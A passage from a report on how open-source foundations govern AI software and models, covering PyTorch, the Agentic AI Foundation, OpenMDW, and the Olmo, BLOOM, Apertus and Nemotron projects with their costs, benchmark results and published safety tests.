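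The safeguards against relicensing also work less well for models. Linux and PostgreSQL are protected because their copyright is spread across thousands of owners, but a company that trains a model alone can change its terms without anyone else's permission. It can also leave its existing licences in place and keep the weights of its next model private, as Meta did after Llama.

A foundation that owned the Qwen trademark could stop Alibaba from using the name for a closed model, as CNCF can now stop Synadia from selling a proprietary server called NATS. But Alibaba could release its next model under another name, leaving the foundation with a well-known name and no means to train a new model.

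## PyTorch and the Agentic AI Foundation: what AI companies hand over

AI companies have kept control of their models but given foundations much of the software around them. In 2022 Meta handed over PyTorch, the framework that developers use to train most AI models. Since December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and others have handed over tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software.

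### Meta hands over PyTorch

PyTorch lets developers define a neural network, train it and run it on different kinds of chips. Meta wrote it and released it in 2017 under the permissive BSD licence. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, cite a count in which almost 70% of machine-learning papers with published code used it. By September 2022 it had more than 2,400 contributors, according to BigDATAwire's *Meta Transitions PyTorch to the Linux Foundation* (2022).

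That month Meta moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, after more than two years of private talks. The first board had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia, according to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). Meta promised to keep investing in PyTorch and said that the code and the way developers worked on it would not change.

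PyTorch was already open source, so users gained no new rights to the code. The foundation took over the name and the project's accounts, and Meta gave up its formal power to decide PyTorch's future alone.

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* contains the PyTorch Foundation's charter, as amended in January 2026. Each Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and commits for two years. As at CNCF, each appoints one board member, and the board handles money and the brand but not the code. The board cannot change the code's licence, but it can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of the board agrees.

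Business and technical decisions are harder to separate in practice. The Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that the board had discussed which makers' chips PyTorch should support, a technical question with a lot of money at stake. Meta also kept practical control of the code. It runs its own services on the newest version of PyTorch, so the public repository mirrors a copy inside the company. As of July 2024, nearly two years after the handover, only Meta employees could give final approval to changes.

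The foundation also depends on a few companies to pay for testing. The automated tests that check changes to PyTorch cost more than $1.5 million a month, according to PyTorch Foundation (2026). That is over $18 million a year, more than twice what the Linux Foundation budgeted for the Linux kernel in 2025 and as much as 51 Platinum memberships would bring in. Meta and Amazon Web Services pay the largest shares, followed by Nvidia and AMD. The charter forbids the foundation to spend more than it raises, so if Meta stopped paying, the other members would have to pay more or test less. The project's technical council is trying to cut the bill and spread it among more companies.

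In May 2025 the foundation began to take in other projects, starting with vLLM, which runs trained models efficiently, and DeepSpeed, which helps train them across many machines. Ray, which spreads computing work over a group of machines, joined in September. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a Linux Foundation blog post, listed two more by August 2026: Helion, for writing the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and Safetensors, a file format for storing weights. The foundation therefore hosts software and a file format, but no model weights.

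Mark Collier, who came from OpenStack's foundation to run the PyTorch Foundation in February 2026, sees a risk in this growth. In OpenInfra's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, he wrote that OpenStack fragmented quietly, as people made useful extensions that were never merged into the shared code, and rarely through open disputes or forks.

### Who contributed more after the handover

Yue and Nagle tested whether other companies contributed more to PyTorch once Meta no longer controlled it. If AMD spends a year making PyTorch run well on its chips, that work is worth little elsewhere. While Meta controlled PyTorch, it could have dropped support for those chips, and a company that fears this will invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. A firm that only builds applications with PyTorch has less to fear, because the licence guarantees its access and the ordinary commands rarely change. Their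 theory therefore predicts that a neutral foundation will attract chip makers more than application developers.

They collected the commits of 4,138 people from April 2020 to September 2023 and identified employers from email addresses and online profiles. They treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because a few companies already knew of the plan. Their method compares how much different groups changed:

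*Y* = β₁(*G* × *Transition*) + β₂(*G* × *After*) + γ + δ + ε

Here *Y* is 1 if a person committed code in a given month and 0 otherwise. *G* marks the group under study, such as chip makers' employees, and *Transition* and *After* mark the two later periods. The term γ accounts for lasting differences between people, δ for anything that affected everyone in a particular month, and ε for the remaining error. The coefficient β₂ estimates how much more the group under study changed after the handover than the comparison group did.

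Their estimates imply these chances that a contributor would commit code in a given month:

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | Transition | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Chip makers' employees became about twice as likely to commit code to PyTorch, while those at other companies became slightly less likely. Relative to people with no known company, chip makers' employees gained 9.4 percentage points, more than three times the standard error. Google, Intel and Apple increased their work, but Nvidia, which had contributed for years, did not. Nearly all of Google's work went into making PyTorch run on its own chips.

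The result is weaker for outside companies as a whole. Yue and Nagle report an increase of about 25%, but they divided it by the later level. Measured from the starting level, it is about 35%. The gain after the handover is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is an obvious rival explanation, since it raised interest in AI just after the handover. Yue and Nagle therefore looked at TensorFlow, a competing framework that stayed under Google's control. Chip makers did not increase their work there relative to other companies, so a general rush into AI is an unlikely cause. The comparison assumes that work on the two frameworks is independent, and Yue and Nagle acknowledge that it may not be. Chip makers might have moved engineers from TensorFlow to PyTorch simply because PyTorch was winning.

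Meta's participation rose before the announcement and then fell sharply. Unusually many of its experienced developers made their last commits just before the announcement. Meta chose when to hand the project over, so the figures can't show whether the foundation caused the fall or Meta had already planned to contribute less. Overall, participation in PyTorch rose very little. Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no part in the analysis, and the result is not very favorable to foundations.

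Meta also remained by far the largest contributor. Its employees made 52,851 commits in the period, while employees of Nvidia, the second-largest company contributor, made 4,028. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) found that Meta wrote about 80% of company commits before the handover. Yue and Nagle's totals up to 2024 give almost the same share. Osborne and colleagues also cite research on Eclipse, a set of programming tools, where IBM dominated projects long after it had set up a foundation for them. Meta's share is above the 50% threshold that researchers derived from OpenStack, so a steward should still be watching PyTorch closely.

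Neutral control brought in work from companies whose own products depended on PyTorch. A single model line would probably attract less outside work, because few other companies depend on it the way AMD depends on PyTorch.

### Why companies donate AI software

Cailean Osborne, who led the study of company-hosted projects, also asked why companies give AI software away. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* covers 43 donations to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. PyTorch was one, and the other 42 went to the foundation's AI and data arm. Osborne read the companies' technical pitches and blog posts, collected questionnaires from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

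The study sorted the motives into three kinds. Converted from percentages, the questionnaire results were:

| Motive | Kind | Maintainers who called it important (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | Economic | 16 |
| Wider use of the software | Technical | 14 |
| The foundation's support services | Economic | 14 |
| Open governance | Social | 13 |
| The company's reputation | Social | 12 |
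| Faster development | Technical | 11 |
| Influence over industry standards | Technical | 10 |

Companies mostly saw open governance as a means to their other goals. The maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, said firms avoid contributing to a project that a possible competitor controls. Respondents from Kedro, which came from a consultancy, said clients had asked what would happen if the Kedro team disappeared. Ludwig's maintainer had donated the project partly to keep it going after leaving the company that owned it.

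Six of the 16 maintainers said that developers had pushed for the donation, while seven said that managers had made the decision. Developers had some personal motives, such as giving something back or improving their reputations and job prospects. Two people at Kedro were glad to use the chat tools their employer had restricted.

Outside contributors did not always come as hoped. A Kedro maintainer had rejected outside code because it was not good enough, and Ludwig's maintainer pointed out that training newcomers takes the company time and money. A maintainer of Elyra, another machine-learning tool, said that such projects "are still driven by the main inventors", which fits the figures for PyTorch.

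The study has a small sample of sixteen self-selected responses, and Osborne's work as a research contractor for the Linux Foundation may have influenced who replied and what they said. Nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire, so the study's explanations of Meta's decision are guesses by people on other projects. Several of them thought Meta wanted to finish off TensorFlow by making PyTorch the industry standard.

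In 2024 Osborne noted that companies had released models but never transferred one to a foundation for open governance. One possible reason was that nobody had an established way to govern something so expensive to develop and maintain. Another was that a company could get the benefits of wide use just by publishing the weights. Jamison and Yu's estimates support the second reason, because in their model a company gains from outside developers without giving up any control.

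### The Agentic AI Foundation

The next large donations were also software. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation with donations from three companies (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to connect to outside tools and data. OpenAI gave AGENTS.md, a convention for a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project. Block, a payments company, gave goose, an open-source agent.

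Eight companies became Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's *Members* page lists this class as limited to eight and unavailable. Each Platinum member pays $350,000 a year and has a guaranteed board seat. Gold members pay $200,000 and compete for shared seats. Non-profits, universities and governments can join for free but cannot vote.

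These eight companies also control the admission of technical projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, each has one representative on the committee that sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The companies also chair all of the foundation's first seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agents' identity. Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, but money and technical decisions are much less separate than at CNCF, whose board elects only some of the technical committee. No single company can control the Agentic AI Foundation, but the eight could if they acted together.

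The Agentic AI Foundation grew quickly. It had 146 members by February 2026, when it appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as board chair. TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* later reported 190. In August the foundation took in Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different developers communicate.

On 22 October 2026 it accepted four more projects, which brought its total to ten, as Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, reported:

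- OpenAI gave Open Responses, a common format for requests to AI models, so that developers can switch providers without rewriting much code.
- Anthropic gave Agent Skills, a standard way to package instructions, examples and scripts for agents.
- Hugging Face gave OpenEnv, which makes it easier to move simulated training environments from one training system to another.
- Alibaba gave OpenSandbox, a set of tools for managing such environments.

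### Why the tools and not the models

Brian Fagioli, who runs the technology site NERDS.xyz, called the launch "smoke and mirrors". Slashdot's *OpenAI Joins the Linux Foundation's New Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) quotes his argument that the companies gave the parts that threatened them least and kept their models and training data. He also argued that the arrangement didn't oblige them to share anything substantial and let them influence the standards before more open projects could compete. A Slashdot reader added that AGENTS.md is just a text file.

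The foundation's supporters reply that companies need a common standard at these layers. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told TechIntelPro that "fragmented, proprietary approaches don't scale". The Model Context Protocol becomes more useful to Anthropic when OpenAI and Google also support it, but those companies have good reason to hesitate if Anthropic can change it on its own. Chip makers working on PyTorch faced the same risk, and they did more of that work once the risk eased.

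Both sides are largely right. Fagioli's description of the donations is accurate, and the October additions fit it. Alibaba donated OpenSandbox but not Qwen, just as Meta had earlier donated PyTorch but not Llama. But a company can make that choice without acting in bad faith, because a shared protocol helps it sell its models, while a shared model would compete with them.

Fagioli's worry about influence over standards is more convincing, because the donors sit on the committee that chooses future projects. The evidence so far is mixed. The committee accepted projects from Hugging Face and Alibaba, which are not among the eight Platinum members, but two of October's four additions came from the companies that had donated two of the first three projects.

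### OpenMDW, a licence for models

The Linux Foundation has also tried to make published models easier to share. In 2025 it and the PyTorch Foundation introduced OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for AI models. Software licences deal mainly with source code, and many companies' own model licences restrict use. OpenMDW covers a model's architecture and weights, along with any code, documentation, data and evaluation materials the developer releases with them. Anyone may use, change and redistribute all of it under one set of terms.

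Version 1.1 of the licence, which also explicitly covers the model's output, came out on 28 May 2026. According to Linux Foundation (2026), Nvidia said the same day that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families: Nemotron for AI agents, Cosmos for simulation, Isaac GR00T for robots and Ising for quantum computing. Models it had already published did not change licence automatically.

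By 31 August cross had found 48 groups of releases under OpenMDW, from 12 publishers. The count left out copies and converted versions of the same model, which would have made the licence look more popular. Nvidia published 30 of the 48 groups. The other publishers included Arcee AI, with its Trinity language models, and Poolside, with its Laguna coding models.

These numbers are small beside Alibaba's 460 open models, although a release group can contain several models. Most of the best-known model lines use other licenses. Even Meta, whose donation of PyTorch started the PyTorch Foundation, did not choose OpenMDW for Muse Spark Open.

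OpenMDW would remove several of the problems that Llama's licence creates for a foundation inheriting a model, but the foundation would get only what the company had chosen to publish. A developer can release weights alone under OpenMDW, keep the training data and code private, and never publish another model. The licence therefore helps a foundation preserve and maintain a model, but does little to help it train the next one.

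### The missing "Linux" of AI models

Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter on AI, uses the name PARK for four basic layers of AI systems: PyTorch, AI models, Ray and Kubernetes. The Linux Foundation hosted all of them except the models. Zemlin remarked in the foundation's 2025 report that there had been no "Linux" of AI models. He also wrote that open-source developers had no good way to get training data at scale, because owners were closing off their content.

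Open models now compete with proprietary ones much more closely than Zemlin's statement suggests. But each leading line of open models belongs to one company, whereas many rival companies share the cost of developing Linux.

The Linux Foundation's additions since the report have not filled the gap. The PyTorch Foundation's six projects are software for building, running and storing models, and the four projects that the Agentic AI Foundation accepted in October are standards and tools. The Linux Foundation also hosts the small RWKV project and the Open Model Initiative, a collaboration on openly licensed models, but neither rivals the leading systems.

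Outside the foundations, the US Department of Energy and its national laboratories are working with Arcee on Genesis-Science-1, a scientific model with around a trillion parameters, which they plan to release openly. The project has a public sponsor, but it depends on one company's next generation of models.

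## Olmo, BLOOM and Apertus: models trained without a corporate owner

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American charity, trains the Olmo models. BigScience, a volunteer project, trained BLOOM in 2022, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025. The Open Model Initiative, which the Linux Foundation adopted in 2024, set out to train models but has not yet announced one.

### Ai2 and Olmo

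Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in Seattle in 2014. It is a 501(c)(3) charity like the Apache Software Foundation, but it employs its own researchers and had about 200 staff in early 2026. It released the first Olmo in early 2024. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, which has models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Olmo is fully open, and Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different stages of training. Outsiders can start from any of those stages. Most developers of open-weight models release only the final version. When Olmo 3 came out, for instance, Alibaba had not published the base version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, meaning the model before post-training.

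To check its changes to the training method, the Apertus team repeated a small part of Olmo 2's training and found that the changes made training 30–40% more efficient. The team had no connection with Ai2, but could do this because the charity had published its recipe.

Allen's company funded Ai2 at first, and his estate did later. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. In August 2025 Ai2 also won $152 million over five years, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia (Ai2, 2025). The money pays for open models for scientific research and supports four universities. Nvidia also makes the chips in the project's computing cluster, which began operating in May 2026.

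### Olmo's builders leave for Microsoft

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told the Seattle news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work at the frontier of large-scale AI, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. "The cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary," Hilf said. The board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donated money.

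Microsoft soon hired Farhadi along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two of its research leaders, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. The Olmo 3 report lists six of them among its 30 core contributors. Lambert, the newsletter writer, was also one of the 30 and left Ai2 separately. Lambert recalled in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* never getting another big post-training project started after Olmo 3.

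Hilf said that everything planned for 2026 was fully funded, so a lack of money at Ai2 was not why the researchers left. Funding for later years was in doubt. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was going to replace Ai2's general annual funding with grants for particular proposals, and would probably prefer practical uses of AI to building models. The fund replied that Ai2's work and mission were unchanged and that it was still developing its strategy.

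A charity can therefore lose a model team for much the same reason as a company. Alibaba wanted to prioritize products, and Ai2's main donor apparently wanted applications. Unlike Alibaba's departing staff, Ai2's left behind a public account of most of how they made Olmo 3.

### What Ai2 has released since

In March 2026 Ai2 also released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with a different internal design. According to Ai2 (2026), it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on a general-knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens. Such savings matter more to a developer with little money than to a company with a large budget.

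Peter Clark, the interim chief executive, said in a May interview with Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental to what we do". Clark also named scientific discovery, robotics and the environment as priorities. Iz Beltagy, one of the original Olmo researchers, returned to lead the team's research, and Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) quotes Beltagy on plans for new designs and larger pre-training runs.

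In October Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many of the largest open models work this way, so Ai2 may be preparing a bigger Olmo. But the releases Ai2 listed from August to November include no new general-purpose model. They include a model that writes scientific reports, another that analyses satellite data, and a simulator for robot research. On 1 December Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which its *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes as fully open.

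Google's latest donation to Ai2 will also pay for applied work to turn a Google weather model into an open-source tool for projecting climate change. Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reported that the company was giving Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits.

### BLOOM and the volunteers

BigScience grew out of talks that began in late 2020 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the two French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a national research computer with close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. They settled on a language model of more than 100 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, because companies were training most such models in private. *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper on the model, says that work started after the French agency GENCI awarded the computing time. The finished model has 176 billion parameters.

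More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues could trace direct contributions to only 365 of them (*BigScience*, 2022). Participants formed 30 working groups on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. They made decisions by consensus, so a group had to address the concerns of everyone affected before moving on. They also wrote an ethical charter and adopted it by questionnaire so that people who had missed the meetings could still take part.

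Although BLOOM had no corporate owner, it depended on Hugging Face as its host. When BigScience could not reach a decision by consensus before a deadline, the company often put in its own staff and resources. It also supplied a full-time and a part-time manager. Akiki and colleagues, several of whom worked at Hugging Face, thought it far from certain that BigScience would have succeeded without this support.

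The project tried to write its data rules before it collected any data. Separate groups handled finding, governing, preparing and analysing the text, and participants chose the languages instead of accepting whatever mix they found on the web. They also held events to catalogue language resources, including some that would never be used for BLOOM. The result was ROOTS, a dataset of 1.6 terabytes in many languages. But the training date was fixed, so the groups had to do much of the work in parallel when it should have been done in sequence.

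BigScience also wrote the Responsible AI License for BLOOM. It lets people use and change the model, but bans a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to keep those bans. The Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that restrict use, so a foundation with rules like CNCF's would need to make an exception to accept BLOOM.

### Why there was no second BLOOM

BigScience's computing grant covered one model and a limited period. The project considered forming a legal entity that could raise money and hire people, but this would have taken too long. Staying informal made it easier for employees of AI companies to join as individuals, without formal approval from their managers. It also meant that the project could not pay anyone and had money only for computing, not for other expenses such as fees for licensed text. Some companies' lawyers were wary of a project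 with no legal entity behind it.

The last workshop took place in May 2022 and the model came out in July. Some participants then started BigCode, a project on models that write computer code, and others worked on speech or on library collections. Of the 24 people who answered a survey at the end, almost 70% said they would join a follow-up project, but they were presumably among the keenest participants.

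Garrido-Merchán, who counts BigScience as an example of shared governance, draws on Elinor Ostrom's research into communities that jointly manage fisheries, forests and pastures. Ostrom found that the communities that lasted had rules about what members must contribute as well as what they may take. BLOOM's licence had rules about use, but nothing required users to help pay for the next model, which would have needed another supercomputer grant.

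### Apertus, a public model

Apertus comes from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). In 2025 they published models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the data recipes, code and checkpoints. CSCS granted time on its supercomputer, Alps, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). That paper lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, most of them at the three institutions.

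The institutions also make the decisions. Two EPFL professors, Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, lead the project with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, and hpc-ch's *Apertus* mentions a steering committee for the wider Swiss AI Initiative. Users can report faults, and the team says it used their feedback on the first version. But unlike Apache's members, users don't elect anyone, and unlike the Linux Foundation's members, they don't buy seats.

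The Apertus team wanted its model to comply with European data rules. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs to stay away. The team excluded from its training data any pages whose owners had done this by January 2025, even if a web archive had already copied them. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

The team used Goldfish loss to stop the model from reciting its sources. This method skips some tokens in every passage during training, so the model is never trained to predict the whole text. The team tested it by adding book extracts to the training data, some of them up to 128 times. Of 10,672 extracts, the model reproduced only 22 nearly word for word. All 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. These works also appear across the web in slightly different layouts, and the method skipped different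 tokens in each copy.

Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of that text was not in English. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that people had downloaded the model more than four million times by September 2026. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino chose Apertus to translate administrative documents, and Singapore's national AI programme built on it because researchers there needed to know exactly what data it was trained on.

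On 24 July 2026 the three institutions released Apertus 1.5. Public AI, which runs the model for users outside Switzerland, reported in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the developers continued pre-training the old weights, with 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one. The new version accepts images and can reason through a problem before answering. The developers plan to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027.

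### What training costs

Ettinger and colleagues give an unusually clear account of what a model cost to develop. The main work on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, with 47 days for pre-training and related stages and nine for post-training. At $2 per GPU-hour (one chip working for an hour), that is $2.75 million. This excludes salaries, earlier experiments, and the improved 3.1 versions that Ai2 trained afterwards.

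The experiments can cost much more than the final run. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the computing goes to exploratory work. If that held for Olmo 3, the total would be about $15 million.

Training the largest Apertus model took around 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs with overheads included, or 8.8 million GPU-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At Olmo's price of $2 per GPU-hour, 6 to 8.8 million GPU-hours would cost $12–18 million. The comparison is rough because the Swiss machine uses a different chip and the team didn't rent it.

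Software foundations already handle sums of this size. The Linux Foundation's 2025 budget for the Linux kernel was about three times the cost of Olmo 3's main run, and a year of PyTorch's automated tests costs about as much as the higher estimate for Apertus. A foundation with several rich members could probably pay for a model of either size if its members wanted one.

Staff would add a lot to the cost. If Ai2 divided its grant from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation among its roughly 200 employees, each would get about $152,000 a year and nothing would be left for computers. A foundation would also have to pay for new training runs regularly, while the software foundations can rely on companies to pay most of their developers. Hilf was talking about much larger models, which cost companies far more.

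Training a model on a public supercomputer leaves less computing power for other scientists. A 4,096-GPU run occupies 38% of Alps's 10,752 GPUs for three months. The Apertus community lead admitted to Ibrahim that people disagree about how Switzerland shares out this computing power.

### How the models compare with company models

Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo beside other open models. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

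| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32B) | Olmo 2 (32B) | Apertus (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 70.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 90.2 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 88.8 |

Olmo 3.1 performs nearly as well as a Qwen 3 model of the same size, though Ai2 trained it on only about a sixth as many tokens. It did better than Qwen in mathematics and worse in science and programming. But Qwen 3 dates from the spring of 2025, and companies have since released stronger models, many of them much larger. Lambert, who worked on Olmo, called it "obviously" far from the frontier, even among models of its own size. He also thought that fully open post-training methods were falling further behind.

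Apertus did badly on mathematics and programming because, like Olmo 2, it answered without reasoning through the problem first. It also scored below Olmo 2 on general knowledge and science, although it has more than twice as many parameters. The strict data rules and the wide spread of languages may both have lowered these scores, but the table doesn't show the effect of each. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus was the strongest on multilingual tests of the open pre-trained models they compared.

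An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's languages. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026, though it found version 1.5 better. Schlag said in the CSCS release (2026) that the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A user who needs a model they can inspect may accept the gap, but Apertus could not replace Qwen for someone who needs an AI agent.

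BLOOM matched GPT-3 in size about two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the largest fully open model to date, but BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters, so they presumably also counted the amount of training text.

### Published safety tests

The Apertus team ran several safety tests and published the results beside those of other models. One test, HarmBench, measures how often a model gives harmful help on subjects such as biological weapons and cybercrime. The larger Apertus model did so in 31.9% of cases, against 22.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, 38.8% for Llama 3.3 and 10.6% for Qwen2.5. Most of Apertus's failures came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On direct requests, it gave harmful help in 10.3% of cases, against 24.7% for Llama.

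The team chose not to work on jailbreak resistance because anyone who has the weights can undo safety training by training the model further. They relied more on filtering the pre-training data and left it to whoever runs the model to block harmful requests. Their argument is reasonable, but users such as cantons and newsrooms may have nobody able to do that work.

The developers also tested dangerous requests by hand, including some about chemical and nuclear weapons, and decided themselves that nothing they found should delay the release. They published safety results for 12 languages, while their post-training data covered 149. When Apertus 1.5 came out, Public AI said a technical report with benchmark results would follow, so users had the new weights before the full results.

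Olmo 3's main results table covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction-following, knowledge and chat, but not safety. BigScience, which had a working group on fairness, released BLOOM two years before the safety benchmark HarmBench existed.

### The Open Model Initiative

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion models let people generate images on their own computers, and many small companies built products around them. With Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, Stability AI introduced a monthly fee and limits on use (Wallace, 2024, *Linux Foundation Adopts Open Model Initiative to Preserve Open-Source AI*). Three of the companies that depended on such models, CivitAI, ComfyOrg and Invoke, responded by founding the Open Model Initiative. The Linux Foundation took it in on 12 August 2024 (Linux Foundation, 2024).

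The initiative's founders wanted models with licences that nobody could revoke, and particularly objected to clauses that force users to delete a model when the licence ends. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI arm, published three criteria for the initiative's models. The models must have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, which BLOOM's licence would fail. They must also be good enough for creative work, and deal with serious complaints from artists whose names or work appear in the model without their consent.

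Wallace expected a first test version by the end of 2024. In February 2026 Huang, who chairs the initiative's technical committee, said its first phase had set up working groups and chosen focus areas, but did not mention a trained model. Huang lists committee members from Tencent, the Beijing Academy of AI, several universities and two projects that make software for running models, but none from the three founding companies.

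The second phase has more modest aims. The initiative has started an image-generation "speedrun", a contest to train a small model to a set quality as quickly as possible. It also plans to publish training recipes and a shared register of benchmarks. Volunteers can divide this work much more easily than one enormous training run. The recipes might help someone train a model later, but the companies that lost free use of Stable Diffusion still have no replacement from the initiative.

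LF AI & Data offers its projects the usual foundation services, but does not list computing power among them. The Open Model Initiative has a legal home but has not announced a supercomputer or produced a model. BigScience used a supercomputer to produce a model, then stopped because it had no legal body.

### How far each project got

| | Olmo | BLOOM | Apertus | Open Model Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
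| Money | Paul Allen's foundation; about $30 million a year from Nvidia and the US government | Computing grant and Hugging Face's staff time | Swiss public institutions | Foundation services; no announced training budget |
| Computing for the largest model | 1.4 million GPU-hours | Time on a machine with about 2,700 GPUs | 6–9 million GPU-hours | None announced |
| People | About 200 staff, 30 of them core contributors to Olmo 3 | 365 known contributors, mostly unpaid | Core team of 17, about 70 others | Committee from companies and universities |
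| Distance from the best models at release | Close to Qwen 3 of the same size; far behind the frontier | GPT-3's size, two years later | About two years, by one user's estimate | No model |
| Published safety tests | None in Olmo 3's main results; the Apertus team tested Olmo 2 | Work on fairness | Several benchmarks and manual tests | Planned benchmarks, not specifically on safety |
| Successors | Three generations since 2024, then Olmo Hybrid | None | Version 1.5; version 2.0 due in 2027 | None |
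| Stewardship | Continuing | Preserving | Maintaining, with a first step towards continuing | None yet |

BLOOM is still available, and Linåker and colleagues found 162 models and 10 datasets on BigScience's Hugging Face page, where the volunteers could keep them for free. But BLOOM has only been preserved, which is the lowest level, while two smaller teams, at Ai2 and the Swiss institutions, went further. These institutions existed before their models, had salaried staff, and could apply for another grant when one ran out. A software foundation is permanent in the same way, but it would have to find the researchers and computing power.

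The Apertus 1.5 team did more than maintain the old model, improving its weights and adding new abilities, but it did not train a new one. Whether the Swiss can keep this up depends on how much public institutions will spend and how much time on the Alps supercomputer other scientists will give up. Olmo has lasted longest, but it has lost many of its builders, and its main donor may not want to pay for much larger models.

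If Ai2 stopped training Olmo, another group could continue from a published checkpoint. It would need a few million dollars for a run the size of Olmo 3, several times that for experiments, and staff with the same skills as the people Microsoft has just hired. One donor or government could provide the money, or several companies could share the cost.

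## The Nemotron Coalition and proposals for a shared model

In March 2026 Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight smaller AI companies to build open models together (Nvidia, 2026). Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, called frontier models "a major investment most organizations can't make alone" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who used to work on Olmo at Ai2, thinks that one company's backing won't last and that a wider group will eventually have to pay.

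### What the members contribute

Nemotron is Nvidia's own model line, and the Coalition is helping to build its fourth generation. Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI are developing the base model together on Nvidia's cloud service. The other founding members will mostly help after pre-training:

| Founding member | Main business | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Language models | Developing the base model with Nvidia |
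| Black Forest Labs | Image and video models | Skills in handling images and video |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | Performance requirements and evaluation datasets |
| LangChain | Software for building agents | Tool use, long tasks and testing |
| Perplexity | AI search | Experience of developing models for many users |
| Reflection AI | Open models | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Models for Indian languages | Speech and local languages |
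| Thinking Machines Lab | Models and training tools | Data |

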